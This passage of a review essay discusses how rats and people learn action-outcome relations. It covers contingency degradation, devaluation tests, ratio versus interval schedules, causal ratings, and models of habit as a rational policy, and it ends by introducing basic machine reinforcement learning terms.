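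People's mistakes may be more revealing. When one cause is much stronger than another, people tend to rate the weaker one too low, even after allowing for how often the two occur together. In Rottman's experiments, participants learned about two causes either from trials in rapid succession or from one trial a day on a smartphone for several weeks. In both cases, they partly controlled for the other cause but undervalued the weaker one. A correct causal calculation does not produce this error, and neither does the delta rule once learning is complete, because by then it has reached the same regression coefficients.

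### Does free food weaken what the rat knows?

Degradation should weaken the rat's association between pressing and its food if the context competes with the action for associative strength, but not if the rat merely compares pressing with waiting. Crimmins and colleagues tested this by combining degradation with devaluation. They first delivered free food that matched the outcome of one response, and then tested whether each response still depended on the value of its outcome.

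In the first two experiments, rats had two levers, each earning a different food. Giving one food for free reduced pressing on the lever that earned it, but this response remained sensitive to devaluation. The rats therefore seemed to have kept the association between the response and the food, and to have pressed less for some other reason.

But the rats could also have learned to associate each lever, as an object in a particular place, with a particular food. Free pellets need not weaken this association, because they arrive while the lever is in view. A rat with an aversion to pellets might then show a Pavlovian response, avoiding the pellet lever because it reminds the rat of pellets, even if the rat knows nothing about pressing.

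For the third experiment, Crimmins and colleagues therefore used one vertical lever that rats could push to the left for one food and to the right for the other. The lever itself was now paired equally with both foods, so only the direction of the push predicted which food a rat would get. Free food again reduced the response that earned the same food. This time, the degraded response was not sensitive to devaluation, while the other response was. Crimmins and colleagues conclude that free outcomes can weaken one action-outcome association and leave others intact.

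A response that has already declined has less room to decline further, which could make a devaluation effect harder to detect. If the conclusion is right, though, it is evidence against the idea that degradation changes only the comparison between pressing and waiting. It also raises doubts about the two-lever experiments elsewhere in this literature, because a devaluation effect on one of two levers may partly reflect what the rat knows about the levers as objects.

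Context competition and causal learning can both explain the result of the third experiment. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, A falls to zero, and a causal learner comes to believe that pushing left has no effect on the food. Perez and Dickinson's model can also explain the result. The rate correlation for the degraded response falls to zero, so goal-directed strength disappears, leaving only habit.

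Their model explains the decline in pressing itself less well. Presses in these experiments are rewarded as often as before, so habit strength should grow to replace the lost goal-directed strength. Taken literally, the model predicts that pressing will fall when free food begins and later recover as a habit. Adding a term for the context could remove this predicted recovery, and the signalling results are a separate reason to add one.

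The third experiment also complicates the usual interpretation of a failed devaluation test as evidence of habit. The rats' remaining pushes to the degraded side would look like a habit, but the experimenters had weakened the rats' knowledge of the outcome and done nothing to strengthen a habit. Urcelay and Jonkman's delay may also have weakened knowledge of the outcome in their rats.

### A signal in the striatum

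Brain recordings might show whether an animal tracks contingency separately from reward. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine and acetylcholine in the dorsomedial striatum of mice, the region that rats need for sensitivity to devaluation. After 15 sessions in which every press earned food, dopamine rose when the food arrived, while acetylcholine briefly dipped and then rebounded.

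The researchers next rewarded only half of the presses. After an unrewarded press, dopamine hardly rose, but acetylcholine still dipped and rebounded. Dopamine therefore depended on the food, whereas acetylcholine seemed to reflect what the mouse had learned about pressing.

In the degradation phase, food came at random times, once every 80 seconds on average. After eight days, the mice pressed less, though they visited the food tray as often as before. The acetylcholine pattern after presses had disappeared, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern encodes the contingency between action and outcome.

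However, presses no longer earned any food in this phase, so Chen and colleagues' procedure cannot rule out extinction. The acetylcholine signal might have disappeared just because food had stopped following presses. Hammond avoided this confound by keeping the chance of reward after a press constant. To link the signal to contingency, an experimenter would have to do the same and show that the signal still disappears when free food is added.

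The researchers also delayed the food by five seconds. Every press still earned a pellet, and the mice pressed as much as before, but over six days the acetylcholine signal shrank after presses and grew when the food arrived. The signal evidently depends on timing as well as contingency.

The dopamine recordings are compatible with competition from the context. If dopamine reflects prediction error, it should respond only slightly less to free food once the chamber predicts it. With one pellet every 80 seconds, the chance of food in any given second is about 1.3%, so even a mouse that has learned this perfectly will find each pellet almost completely surprising.

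### Free food after habit training

A habit should resist degradation because it contains no information about the outcome that free food could contradict. In Hammond's procedure, presses also continue to produce food at the old rate, which should maintain the stimulus-response link. Any decline in pressing would have to come from the free food strengthening other activities. Results from Vandaele and colleagues' signalled trials and Barker and colleagues' two-lever experiment fit this prediction.

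Mukherjee, Rougeux and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, trained mice for much longer on an interval schedule. The mice had eaten an ordinary diet or one of two high-fat diets in adolescence. As adults, they pressed for pellets for 17 days on a variable interval of 60 seconds. In the degradation phase, half of each diet group still earned pellets by pressing, while the other half received them at the same average interval whatever they did.

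According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the diet with the most fat made both sexes insensitive to changes in the pellets' value and in the contingency. The other high-fat diet impaired sensitivity only to value in males and only to contingency in females. If that is right, an animal can fail one test of goal-directed action and pass the other. But no direct comparison found that diet altered the effect of devaluation or degradation, so the apparent differences between groups may be due to chance.

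The procedure also makes the degradation results hard to interpret. Presses in the degraded groups earned nothing, so even a habit should have weakened in time. And between the last devaluation test of the original training and the degradation phase, the experimenters rewarded presses on the previously inactive lever for eight days. This reversal may have made the mice pay attention to their actions again.

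The free food may have a similar effect, since unexpected rewards restored goal-directed control in Bouton's laboratory. A habitual rat might become goal-directed during the treatment, learn that pressing makes no difference and then press less. The experimenter would conclude that the rat had never formed a habit. Nebe and colleagues raise the related concern that people may find free rewards as conspicuous as a sudden loss of a reward's value.

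Evidence from the brain suggests that the two tests depend on partly different processes. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* points out that in Balleine and Dickinson's 1998 study, damage to the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, impaired rats' sensitivity to devaluation but not to degradation. The rats could still learn that an action no longer affected its outcome, but they could not adjust when the outcome's value changed.

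Halbout and colleagues found a difference in the other direction in rats that had received THC, the main psychoactive component of cannabis, as adults. These rats responded normally to devaluation but were more affected by degradation than untreated rats. Sensitivity to contingency can therefore increase without a matching change in sensitivity to value. An experimenter who runs only one test may call an animal habitual when it has lost only one of the two abilities that goal-directed action requires.

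## Human causal judgments under ratio and interval schedules

Researchers can study the belief component of goal-directed action directly by asking people how strongly they think an action causes an outcome. Devaluation tests measure this belief only indirectly, because the results also depend on whether people still want the outcome and act on what they know.

Rate-correlation theory predicts that people will rate an action as more effective on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule, even when each press is equally likely to produce the outcome. The simple contingency predicts equal ratings. Neither schedule delivers outcomes without a press, so P(outcome given no action) is zero and the contingency equals the probability that a press produces the outcome.

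### Ratings in an investment game

In *Human response rates and causality judgments on schedules of reinforcement*, Reed (2001) used a game in which each response was an investment and the outcome was a return on it. In his first experiment, he matched reward rates by using the times between returns on a variable-ratio schedule as the intervals for a variable-interval schedule. In the second, he matched the number of responses per return to that on a 20-second interval schedule.

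People responded faster on the ratio schedule in both experiments. Perez and Dickinson report that participants also rated their responses as more effective on the ratio schedule under both kinds of matching. The result with matched reward rates is more surprising because each response was then more likely to be rewarded on the interval schedule, as in the 1983 rat experiment. People judging by that probability would have rated their responses as more effective on the interval schedule.

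The third experiment compared two interval schedules, one of which rewarded a response only if it came soon after the previous one. This requirement raised both response rates and causal ratings. It also makes returns depend more on response rate, even though neither schedule was a ratio schedule, so the higher ratings don't necessarily show that people infer control from their own fast responding. For example, suppose a return becomes available every 20 seconds on average, and a player can collect it only with a response made within half a second of the previous one. If responses come at random moments, going from 20 to 60 a minute raises the number of returns by about 80%, compared with about 10% on a plain 20-second schedule.

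Reed's earlier work gave different results. *Effect of local context of responding on human judgment of causality* (Reed, 1992) describes a previous experiment in which people rated their responses as more effective on an interval schedule than on a ratio schedule with the same number of responses per outcome. Reed suggested that people give an isolated press full credit for the outcome that follows it, but split the credit among presses in a burst. Interval schedules reward isolated presses more often than ratio schedules do.

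He tested this idea in two experiments with 16 people each, who pressed a space bar to make a triangle flash. In one, a press produced a flash only if at least five seconds had passed since the last press or flash. In the other, people had to press three times within three seconds to produce a flash. Each experiment also included a ratio schedule with the same number of presses per flash and an interval schedule with the same times between flashes.

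Ratings were highest when the presses had to be far apart, although the overall difference was not quite significant (p between 0.07 and 0.08). When the presses had to be close together, ratings were lower than on the other two schedules. Ratings did not differ reliably between the ratio and interval schedules in either experiment.

The lower ratings for bursts are hard to reconcile with the 2001 experiment, in which requiring a short pause raised ratings. The order of conditions may have contributed to the discrepancy, because the schedule with the special requirement always came first in 1992. The tasks also differed, and people may think harder about whether each response is worthwhile when it is an investment. The earlier results therefore weaken the support that Reed's 2001 results give to rate correlation.

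### Two sweet dispensers

Perez, Zhukovsky and colleagues (2016) measured people's behaviour but did not ask for ratings in *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies*. Students pressed a space bar to insert virtual coins into dispensers that sometimes returned a bag of M&Ms. Some dispensers used ratio schedules, and others used the regulated schedule described earlier, which keeps the reward rate nearly constant without favouring long pauses. In this study, the regulated schedule set the chance of reward from the last five pauses instead of the last 50.

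Each student trained for six minutes on each of four dispensers. In data from 36 students, response rates under the schedules ranged from 48 to 54 coins a minute and did not differ reliably (p = 0.84). Perez and colleagues suspect that people didn't slow down because responding took so little effort. The students then had to divide their coins between two dispensers available at once.

In one such test, students put more coins into a ratio dispenser that had paid out on 23% of coins in training than into one that had paid out on 8% (p < 0.01). In the other test, they put more coins into the 8% ratio dispenser than into a regulated dispenser that had also paid out on 8% of coins (p = 0.02).

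Perez and colleagues present this as a challenge to associative theory, because the chance of reward was the same for both dispensers. Extra reward for long pauses cannot explain the preference either. They argue that people formed a stronger causal belief about the ratio dispenser because its correlation was higher, and they predict that people would rate that dispenser as more effective.

However, someone could prefer the ratio dispenser without this belief. On the regulated schedule, 10 coins a minute earn about two bags, the same as 50. The experimenters asked students to win the most sweets with the fewest coins, and promised special rewards to the three most efficient players. A student who noticed that extra coins were wasted on the regulated dispenser had good reason to insert fewer there. Doing so would show sensitivity to how reward changes with pace, but not a weaker belief that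 a coin can produce sweets.

Students also had little time to learn about a correlation. Perez and colleagues simulated 360 ten-second samples, or an hour of responding, whereas each student had six minutes per dispenser, or 36 samples. In the simulation, a response had an 83% chance of occurring in each second. By the ratio formula given earlier, this fairly even pace produces a correlation of only about 0.12 when 8% of responses succeed. Chance typically shifts a correlation measured over 36 samples by about 0.17. If the true correlation on the regulated dispenser is close to zero, nearly a third of students would get misleading evidence, experiencing a higher correlation there than on the ratio dispenser. An average preference could still emerge across 36 people.

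Pérez (2020), in *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate*, trained the same people on ratio and interval schedules, matching the chance of reward in one comparison and the reward rate in another. Performance was higher on the ratio schedule in both. He also compared two types of interval schedule with equivalent correlations but different chances of reward, and found no difference in performance. The theory predicts this result if the correlation determines performance, though finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. Like the dispenser experiment, the study concerns performance and does not establish what people believed.

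### Faster responding with similar beliefs

*Evidence for a dissociation between causal beliefs and instrumental actions* (2020) reports two experiments that measured causal beliefs and performance on ratio and interval schedules with matched chances of reward. In both experiments, people responded more on the ratio schedule but held similar causal beliefs on the two schedules. In the second experiment, where the chance of reward was higher, people gave higher causal ratings but responded less than in the first.

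| Experiment | Matched between schedules | Responding | Causal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed, investment game | Reward rate | Higher on ratio | Higher on ratio |
| Reed, investment game | Chance of reward | Higher on ratio | Higher on ratio |
| Perez and colleagues, choice test | Chance of reward | Higher on ratio | Not measured |
| Pérez | Each in turn | Higher on ratio | None reported |
| *Evidence for a dissociation between causal beliefs and instrumental actions* | Chance of reward | Higher on ratio | Similar |

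The type of schedule affects responding much more consistently than it affects causal ratings. When Reed matched the chance of reward in 2001, ratings were higher under the ratio schedule, but in the 2020 experiments they were not. The simple contingency predicts the later result, since equal chances of reward mean equal contingencies. The later result is a problem for rate-correlation theory if ratings measure the belief that the theory describes.

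A defender of the theory could argue that causal ratings don't measure the belief people use to decide how fast to press. In Reed's triangle task, a rating of 100 meant that the space bar "always caused the triangle to light up", so someone who takes the scale literally will report the chance that a press is rewarded. But to choose a pace, a person needs to know whether more presses will bring more outcomes. On a regulated schedule, a press can have an 8% chance of success even though doubling the pace earns nothing extra. Researchers could measure beliefs about the effect of pace by asking people to predict how many outcomes they would earn at half and at double their usual pace.

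### Correlation or pace

People who respond faster on ratio schedules make more responses and, when the chance of reward is the same, see more outcomes. Their own behaviour, rather than the correlation, may therefore explain their higher ratings. Most of the experiments cannot separate these explanations because people chose their own pace. In Reed's 2001 experiments, ratings rose whenever response rates rose, including in the experiment with two interval schedules.

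The 2020 experiments show that faster responding does not always raise ratings. Reed's 1992 experiments support this conclusion, because people gave the highest ratings when presses had to be far apart, even though they pressed no faster than on the other schedules. Neither set of experiments shows that the correlation raises ratings, but a 2008 brain-imaging study by Tanaka, Balleine and O'Doherty, which Perez and colleagues describe, provides some evidence that it does. The researchers calculated the contingency that each person had experienced, using a method similar to Baum's. This measure correlated with causal ratings and with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

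A better design would control when people respond. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2023), in *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality*, describe a procedure in which researchers tell participants exactly when to act. Two groups could follow the same instructions, making 5 presses in one 20-second period and 15 in the next. On a ratio schedule averaging one outcome per 10 presses, they would produce an average of 0.5 outcomes in the first period and 1.5 in the second. On an interval schedule of about 17 seconds, Baum's formula gives about 0.93 and 1.07. Both groups would average ten presses and one outcome per period, so a difference in their causal ratings could not come from one group responding faster or producing more outcomes.

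### The illusion of control

People often believe that their actions control an outcome that would have occurred just as often without those actions. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues describe it as stronger when the outcome is frequent and when people act often. People who want an outcome tend to keep trying to produce it, so they often see the action and the outcome coincide but rarely see what happens when they do nothing.

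*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) gives an example from a 2020 study by Torres and others. Participants watched 48 trials, and in each one a possible cause was either present or absent.

| | Outcome | No outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cause present | 27 | 9 |
| Cause absent | 9 | 3 |

The outcome occurred in 75% of trials with the cause (27 out of 36) and in 75% of those without it (9 out of 12), so the contingency was zero. Yet only 3% of participants gave a rating of zero on a scale from 0 to 100, and 87% gave ratings of 50 or more.

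More evidence does not reliably correct the mistake. In a 2019 experiment by Barberia and others, people watched 288 trials with the same proportions and judged whether a drug helped fictitious patients recover. Those who gave ratings every 48 trials lowered them slightly over time. Those who gave a rating only at the end were about as wrong as the first group had been after 48 trials. The first group may have learned to compare recovery with and without the drug because they repeatedly estimated how many patients would recover in each case.

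García-Arch and colleagues reanalysed the data from the group that gave repeated ratings and found that about 59% of participants kept a stable illusion, while the rest adjusted their ratings downwards. In a later preregistered study, people who adjusted their ratings also introduced the possible cause less often when they could choose whether to do so. This gave them more chances to see what happened without it.

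On ratio and interval schedules, the action does produce the outcome, so a positive rating is not an illusion. But the same bias could inflate ratings more on one schedule than on the other. People press faster on ratio schedules, so they make more presses and often get more outcomes, which could raise their ratings even if they had not noticed the correlation. Matching reward rates would remove the difference in outcomes but not the difference in pressing.

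This could explain Reed's 2001 ratings, but it makes the 2020 results more puzzling, because faster responding should have raised ratings there too. The bias may be weaker when the action is effective. Instructions also matter. According to Moreno-Fernández and colleagues, judgments become less biased when researchers ask people to act on about half of the trials. In 1992, Reed told his participants that it was to their advantage to press some of the time and not at other times, which may have had a similar effect.

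A high rating alone therefore does not show that someone has detected a contingency. A better measure is to compare it with a rating for outcomes that occur regardless of the action, as Shanks and Dickinson did with replayed flashes. The two conditions still need similar numbers of actions and outcomes.

### Beliefs that do not guide behaviour

Despite these biases, ratings usually follow contingency when it varies widely. In *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia*, 50 people with or without schizophrenia chose between two actions with different contingencies. Both groups favoured the action with the higher contingency (p < 0.001) and rated it as more causal.

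But an accurate rating does not show that the belief controls the action. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, people with and without the disorder gave similar ratings that closely followed the contingency. Higher ratings went with faster responding in both groups, but the shape of this relation differed (p = 0.048). The difference is barely significant, but it illustrates how two people with the same belief could act on it differently.

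A person can correctly report that a key produces chocolate and still press it out of habit when full, so a causal rating cannot stand in for a devaluation test. None of the ratio and interval experiments in the table reports a devaluation test, so the higher ratings Reed found on ratio schedules do not show that people responded in a more goal-directed way on them. His later investment game, in which one currency suddenly lost its value, could connect the two measures. If players rated their presses just before the loss, researchers could check whether those with the strongest causal beliefs cut back the most, and whether any difference between schedules remained among players who gave the same rating.

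## When a habit is the rational policy

Several theorists argue that a habit can be sensible even if it leads to apparent mistakes, such as a rat pressing for food it no longer wants. Working out the consequences of an action takes time and effort, which is worthwhile only if choosing differently would change what the animal gets. On an interval schedule, pressing somewhat faster or slower makes little difference to how much food the animal gets, so it might do well to press without thinking about it.

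Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, put the argument in general form. The net value of any way of deciding is the value of the outcome it leads to, minus the cost of the resources it uses. The main cost is an opportunity cost, meaning whatever the animal could have earned by spending the same time and attention on something else. An exact calculation for every decision would itself use up resources, so they suggest that the brain relies on two rough quantities:

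net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much more reward the best available action brings than a typical one. Average reward is how much reward the animal has recently received per unit of time, which serves as a measure of what it gives up by stopping to think. Boureau and colleagues call the formula a "cartoon summary", and it assumes that an animal's time is either fully taken up by a decision or completely free. Still, it clearly predicts that animals should deliberate more when their choices matter more, and less when time is valuable.

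### What one more press earns

The slope of the feedback function measures how much an extra press adds to income. On a ratio schedule, the slope is the chance that a press earns a pellet, so it is the same at every pace. For an interval schedule with an average interval of T minutes, Baum's formula gives

slope = 1/(1 + TB)²

where B is the number of presses per minute.

| Presses per minute | Pellets per extra press, 1-minute interval | Pellets per extra press, ratio of 20 |
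|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |

At 10 presses a minute, the average press earns more on the interval schedule than on the ratio schedule, 0.09 pellets compared with 0.05. But pressing faster gains little on the interval schedule, because an extra press earns only a sixth of what it would on the ratio schedule.

Suppose the effort of each press is worth 0.01 pellets to the rat. On the interval schedule, extra presses stop being worth the effort at 9 a minute. On the ratio schedule, they are worth that effort however fast the rat presses, so it should speed up until tiredness raises the effort of a press to 0.05 pellets' worth.

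The same figures also show how controllable each schedule is, measured by how much a rat gains from choosing the best pace instead of a random one. If the rat can press 5, 10, 15 or 20 times a minute, the best pace beats the average of the four by 0.30 pellets a minute on the ratio schedule, after subtracting effort, but by only 0.03 on the interval schedule.

The comparison reverses if the rat is choosing between pressing 10 times a minute and not pressing. After subtracting effort, pressing gains it 0.81 pellets a minute on the interval schedule and 0.40 on the ratio schedule. A rat on the interval schedule therefore has more reason to think carefully about whether to press, though less reason to think about how fast. For devaluation tests, the choice of whether to press is at least as relevant as the choice of pace.

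### Arbitration by uncertainty

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has a model-based and a model-free system and follows whichever estimates an action's value with less uncertainty. The model-based system makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are more certain early in training. But working through a model introduces errors that practice does not remove. The model-free system's stored values improve slowly and eventually become more reliable than the model-based estimates.

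In a simple illustration, the uncertainty of a stored value after n trials is 1/n, and that of the model's estimate is 0.02 + 0.1/n, where 0.02 is the error from working through the model. The model's estimate has the lower uncertainty for the first 44 trials, the two are equal at trial 45, and the stored value has the lower uncertainty after that. Control therefore passes to the habit even though the model has not become less accurate.

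This explains why long training might produce habits, but not the effect of schedules. If each press has the same chance of reward, each press gives the animal the same amount of evidence. Rats on ratio schedules press faster, so their stored values should become reliable sooner and they should form habits first, the opposite of what Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983. The theory also does not predict the difference in response rate, because its simulated animal chooses which action to take but not how quickly to act.

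A defender could say that an interval schedule is harder to model, since the chance of reward depends on the time since the last press, and that this would make the model-based estimate less certain. But the hidden timing also makes the results of single presses more variable, which slows the model-free system too, so the explanation works only if the timing impairs the model-based system more.

### The value of information and the cost of delay

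Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, make time the deciding factor. They assume that the goal-directed system is slow and always knows the true value of an action, while the habit system is fast and has only an estimate with a range of uncertainty. The animal deliberates about an action if

value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds of deliberation

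Perfect information has value only if it could change the choice. Suppose a rat's habit system values pressing at 0.6 pellets and grooming at 0.5, and the true value of pressing is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Learning the true value would change the rat's choice only if it is 0.3, in which case switching to grooming gains 0.2 pellets. The information is therefore worth 0.2/3, or about 0.07 pellets. If deliberation takes two seconds and the rat earns one pellet a minute, it loses about 0.03 pellets by deliberating, which is less than the information is worth. At four pellets a minute, it loses about 0.13, so deliberating is no longer worthwhile. After more training, the possible values might narrow to 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65. Pressing is then better than grooming in every case, so the information is worth nothing and the rat presses from habit.

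Keramati and colleagues simulated agents that pressed a lever and then entered a food tray. Devaluation after 40 training trials reduced pressing immediately. After 240 trials it did not, because the agents had stopped deliberating after about 100. These overtrained agents began to deliberate again during the extinction test, and then pressed less. No food arrives in this test, so average reward falls and time spent deliberating forgoes less reward, while the stored values of the two actions move closer together. If rats do the same, the difference between devalued and control groups should appear late in the test, when extinction has already made it harder to see.

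When two levers earn equally valuable foods, the habit system's estimates of their values continue to overlap however long training lasts. More information about those values remains useful, so the agent stays goal-directed, as the rats trained with a choice did. The model predicts that habits will form if one food is clearly better than the other. It also predicts that animals will stay goal-directed when both levers earn the same pellets, since it requires only that the values be equal. Holland's rats formed habits in that case, which counts against the model if both responses were available together, as the model requires.

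The rule gives mixed predictions for the 1983 yoking experiment. When the two groups had equal reward rates, they lost the same amount of food by taking time to think. Each press was more likely to succeed for the interval rats, so the advantage of pressing over other activities should have been clearer, which could have made them habitual sooner. When presses were equally likely to succeed, however, the ratio rats earned more food per minute. They lost more food by taking time to think and also had more practice, so they should have been the habitual group, but only their pressing fell after devaluation.

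The evidence on reward rate is also inconclusive. The rule fits Hu and colleagues' first experiment, but Garr and colleagues' results suggest the opposite.

### The speed of responding

Niv and others used average reward in 2007 to explain how fast animals respond. In their model, an animal chooses both an action and how long to take over it. Acting quickly costs effort and acting slowly wastes time. If k sets the cost of haste and R̄ is average reward per second, net of effort, a pause of τ seconds before a press costs

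k/τ + R̄τ

On a ratio schedule, waiting does not affect the chance of success, so the best pause is the one that makes this cost smallest:

τ = √(k/R̄)

With k at 0.075 and a ratio of 20, the best pause between presses is 3 seconds. The rat then presses 20 times a minute and earns one pellet, but the effort cancels half of that pellet's value. On an interval schedule, a longer pause also raises the chance that food is waiting. With the same k and a one-minute interval, the best pause is about 11 seconds. The rat then presses fewer than six times a minute and still earns 0.9 pellets a minute.

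This account therefore predicts that animals press more slowly on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, even when they earn food at nearly the same rate. It also fits two older results that Perez and Dickinson describe. James Mazur found in 1983 that rats press more slowly when a ratio schedule requires more presses per outcome, and Bradshaw and others found in 1981 that rats press more slowly when an interval schedule has longer intervals.

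The regulated schedule of Pérez, Aitken and colleagues is harder to explain. A rat that maximised its net reward under this schedule would press slowly, but the rats pressed about as fast as on a ratio schedule. They may have learned from individual pauses rather than from their overall reward.

None of this predicts the devaluation result. The model has a single system for choosing, with no separate habit system, and its optimal rate of pressing for worthless food is zero. If it is combined with Keramati and colleagues' rule, a second of thought forgoes the same amount of reward on both schedules when their reward rates are equal, and the interval rat has longer pauses in which to think.

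### How far actions differ in their outcomes

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, use a different measure of whether choosing matters. Instrumental divergence is the degree to which the available actions differ in the outcomes they are likely to produce, regardless of what those outcomes are worth. If two actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, deliberating gives the animal no more control, and Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that a habit might then be the best strategy.

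They measure divergence as how much, in bits, an outcome reveals on average about which of two equally used actions produced it. In their experiments, one kind of slot machine paid a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time, and another kind paid blue 70% of the time and red 30%. Only a green or blue token identifies the kind of machine, and 70% of tokens are green or blue, so the divergence between the two kinds is 0.7 bits. Two machines of the same kind have a divergence of zero.

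In the first experiment, 24 students repeatedly chose a room with two machines, then played only those machines for six trials. When the rooms offered equal expected winnings, the students preferred the one whose machines differed from each other (p < 0.001). A second experiment, with another 24 students, tested whether people simply liked a variety of colours. In some rooms, a computer alternated between the machines, which gave just as much variety but no control. When the computer played in the more varied room and students could play for themselves in the other, they chose the more varied room no more often than chance.

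The winnings were fictitious, and a preference for control does not establish when people act from habit. Mistry and Liljeholm cite more direct evidence from an earlier study by Liljeholm and others, in which people were more sensitive to devaluation when each action had its own distinct outcome. Holland's comparison of different foods with a single food also suggests this.

Whether divergence explains the schedule effect depends on which actions the animal compares. Suppose it compares a second with a press and a second without one. If a press is equally likely to earn a reward on both schedules, divergence is the same on both. If reward rates are equal instead, and a press has a 10% chance of reward for the interval rat and 5% for the ratio rat, divergence is 0.05 bits for the interval rat and 0.03 for the ratio rat. The interval rat should then be more goal-directed, which is the opposite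 of the observed schedule effect.

The prediction changes if the rat compares two speeds of pressing. On a ratio schedule of 20, random pressing at 10 presses a minute gives a 39% chance of at least one pellet in the next minute, and 20 presses a minute gives 63%. On a one-minute interval schedule, both speeds give a 63% chance. The outcomes diverge on the ratio schedule and hardly at all on the interval schedule, so the rat should be more goal-directed after ratio training. Divergence can predict the 1983 result, but only if animals treat different speeds of pressing as different actions. Divergence doesn't predict response rate, because it includes no rule for choosing a speed.

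### A simple default policy

In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) justify habits by the benefits of simplicity. Their simulated agent has two neural networks. A control network chooses the actions, and a default network learns to imitate it. Training maximises

expected reward − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where π is the control policy, π₀ is the default policy and λ sets the weight of the penalty. L(π₀) is the length of the default's description, which measures its complexity. L(π|π₀) is the extra information needed to describe what the control network does, given the default. The agent therefore gains by having a simple default that covers most of its behaviour and by departing from it only when the reward is large enough. In one simulation, a goal appeared in one corner of a maze on 90% of trials and in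 another corner on the rest. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal.

A simple default also helps the agent learn related tasks faster, because it contains what earlier solutions had in common. On this view, habits would benefit even an animal with unlimited time to think.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) describe the tests of habit in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, an earlier version of the work. In training, pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 half of the time, and leisure always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the rewards changed for another 750 trials. In the degradation test, pressing gave nothing and leisure still gave 0.1. In the omission test, in which an animal has to withhold a response to get a reward, pressing gave nothing and leisure gave either 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability.

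The longer the agent had trained, the more slowly its pressing declined in the degradation test. Removing the default network weakened this effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats. However, pressing no longer produced any reward and leisure produced no more than before, so the test measured extinction, unlike Hammond's procedure.

A habit should persist more in the degradation test than in the omission test because continuing to press loses less payoff. If the default stays fixed, the best policy multiplies the default odds of leisure over pressing by exp(d/α), where d is the average payoff of leisure minus that of pressing and α is the weight of the penalty for departing from the default. In these simulations α was 0.1. Suppose long training has left a default of pressing on 90% of trials. In the degradation test, leisure is better by 0.1, so the agent should still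 press on 77% of trials. In the omission test, leisure is better by 0.6, so pressing should fall to about 2% of trials.

The main simulations include neither devaluation nor a comparison between ratio and interval schedules. The theory offers no clear reason to expect the 1983 result, because the default learns whatever the agent does most often, and rats on ratio schedules press more. To simulate devaluation, the researchers would also have to give the control network the food's current value, since in these tests it learns only from the rewards it receives.

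### Why a flat curve does not excuse wasted presses

Of these accounts, only those that measure controllability or divergence across different paces give interval schedules a special tendency towards habit. Their shared weakness is that once a rat no longer wants the food, its feedback function is flat at zero on both schedules. Every press takes effort and earns nothing of value, so the best response rate is zero. If the effort of each press is worth 0.01 pellets, an interval rat that makes 10 presses a minute wastes 0.1 pellets' worth of effort a minute. A ratio rat that makes 20 wastes twice as much, but this small difference could hardly justify ignoring the loss on the interval schedule and attending to it on the ratio schedule.

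The rat can stop pressing without knowing the slope of the feedback function. It needs to know only that pressing produces this food, which is true on both schedules, and that the food is now unpleasant.

The best reply is that an animal has to decide whether to keep an accurate model before it knows that the food will lose its value. The model has two benefits during training: it helps the animal adjust its pace, and it protects against a future change in the food's value. Maintaining the model is worthwhile if

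gain from adjusting pace + value of protection > cost of the model

In the earlier example, the model gains the rat 0.30 pellets a minute on the ratio schedule and 0.03 on the interval schedule. Suppose that protection adds 0.02 on either schedule and keeping the model subtracts 0.10. The ratio rat keeps the model because its total gain of 0.32 exceeds 0.10. The interval rat would gain only 0.05, so it drops the model. When the experimenter later devalues the food, the ratio rat stops pressing because it has a model that it kept for another purpose. The interval rat keeps pressing and wastes effort, but its policy was still the better one on average.

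This reply treats the schedule effect as rational without claiming that the wasted presses are rational, but it assumes that a rat needs a model to find a good pace. On an unchanging ratio schedule, a habit of pressing fast earns as much as using a model to choose the same pace. The gain of 0.30 therefore favours the model only if conditions change often enough for a fixed pace to earn less. Laboratory schedules seldom change that often, yet rats on ratio schedules have stayed goal-directed through long training. They might bring expectations from a less stable world, but those expectations should also keep rats on interval schedules goal-directed. Food also loses some of its value after every large meal, so protection against such losses may be worth much more than 0.02.

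It is also uncertain what resources the model requires. If habitual rats keep their knowledge of the outcome, as Bouton concludes, habit spares them from consulting a model but not from storing it. Saving time is unlikely to be the main benefit, because rats on interval schedules pause for longer between presses. The argument would then depend on habit saving something else, such as attention, which nobody has measured in these experiments.

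An experimenter could test the reply by keeping the interval schedule the same and varying how often the food's value changes during training. One group might train hungry on some days and already full of the food on others, while a second group always trained hungry. If animals keep a model only when it is worth the effort, the first group should remain sensitive to devaluation for longer, even though extra presses produce equally little extra food in both groups.

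## How reward depends on action in machine reinforcement learning

In machine reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding some of its actions. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward that follows an action, often with later rewards given less weight. An action's advantage is how much its average return exceeds the policy's average return in the same situation.

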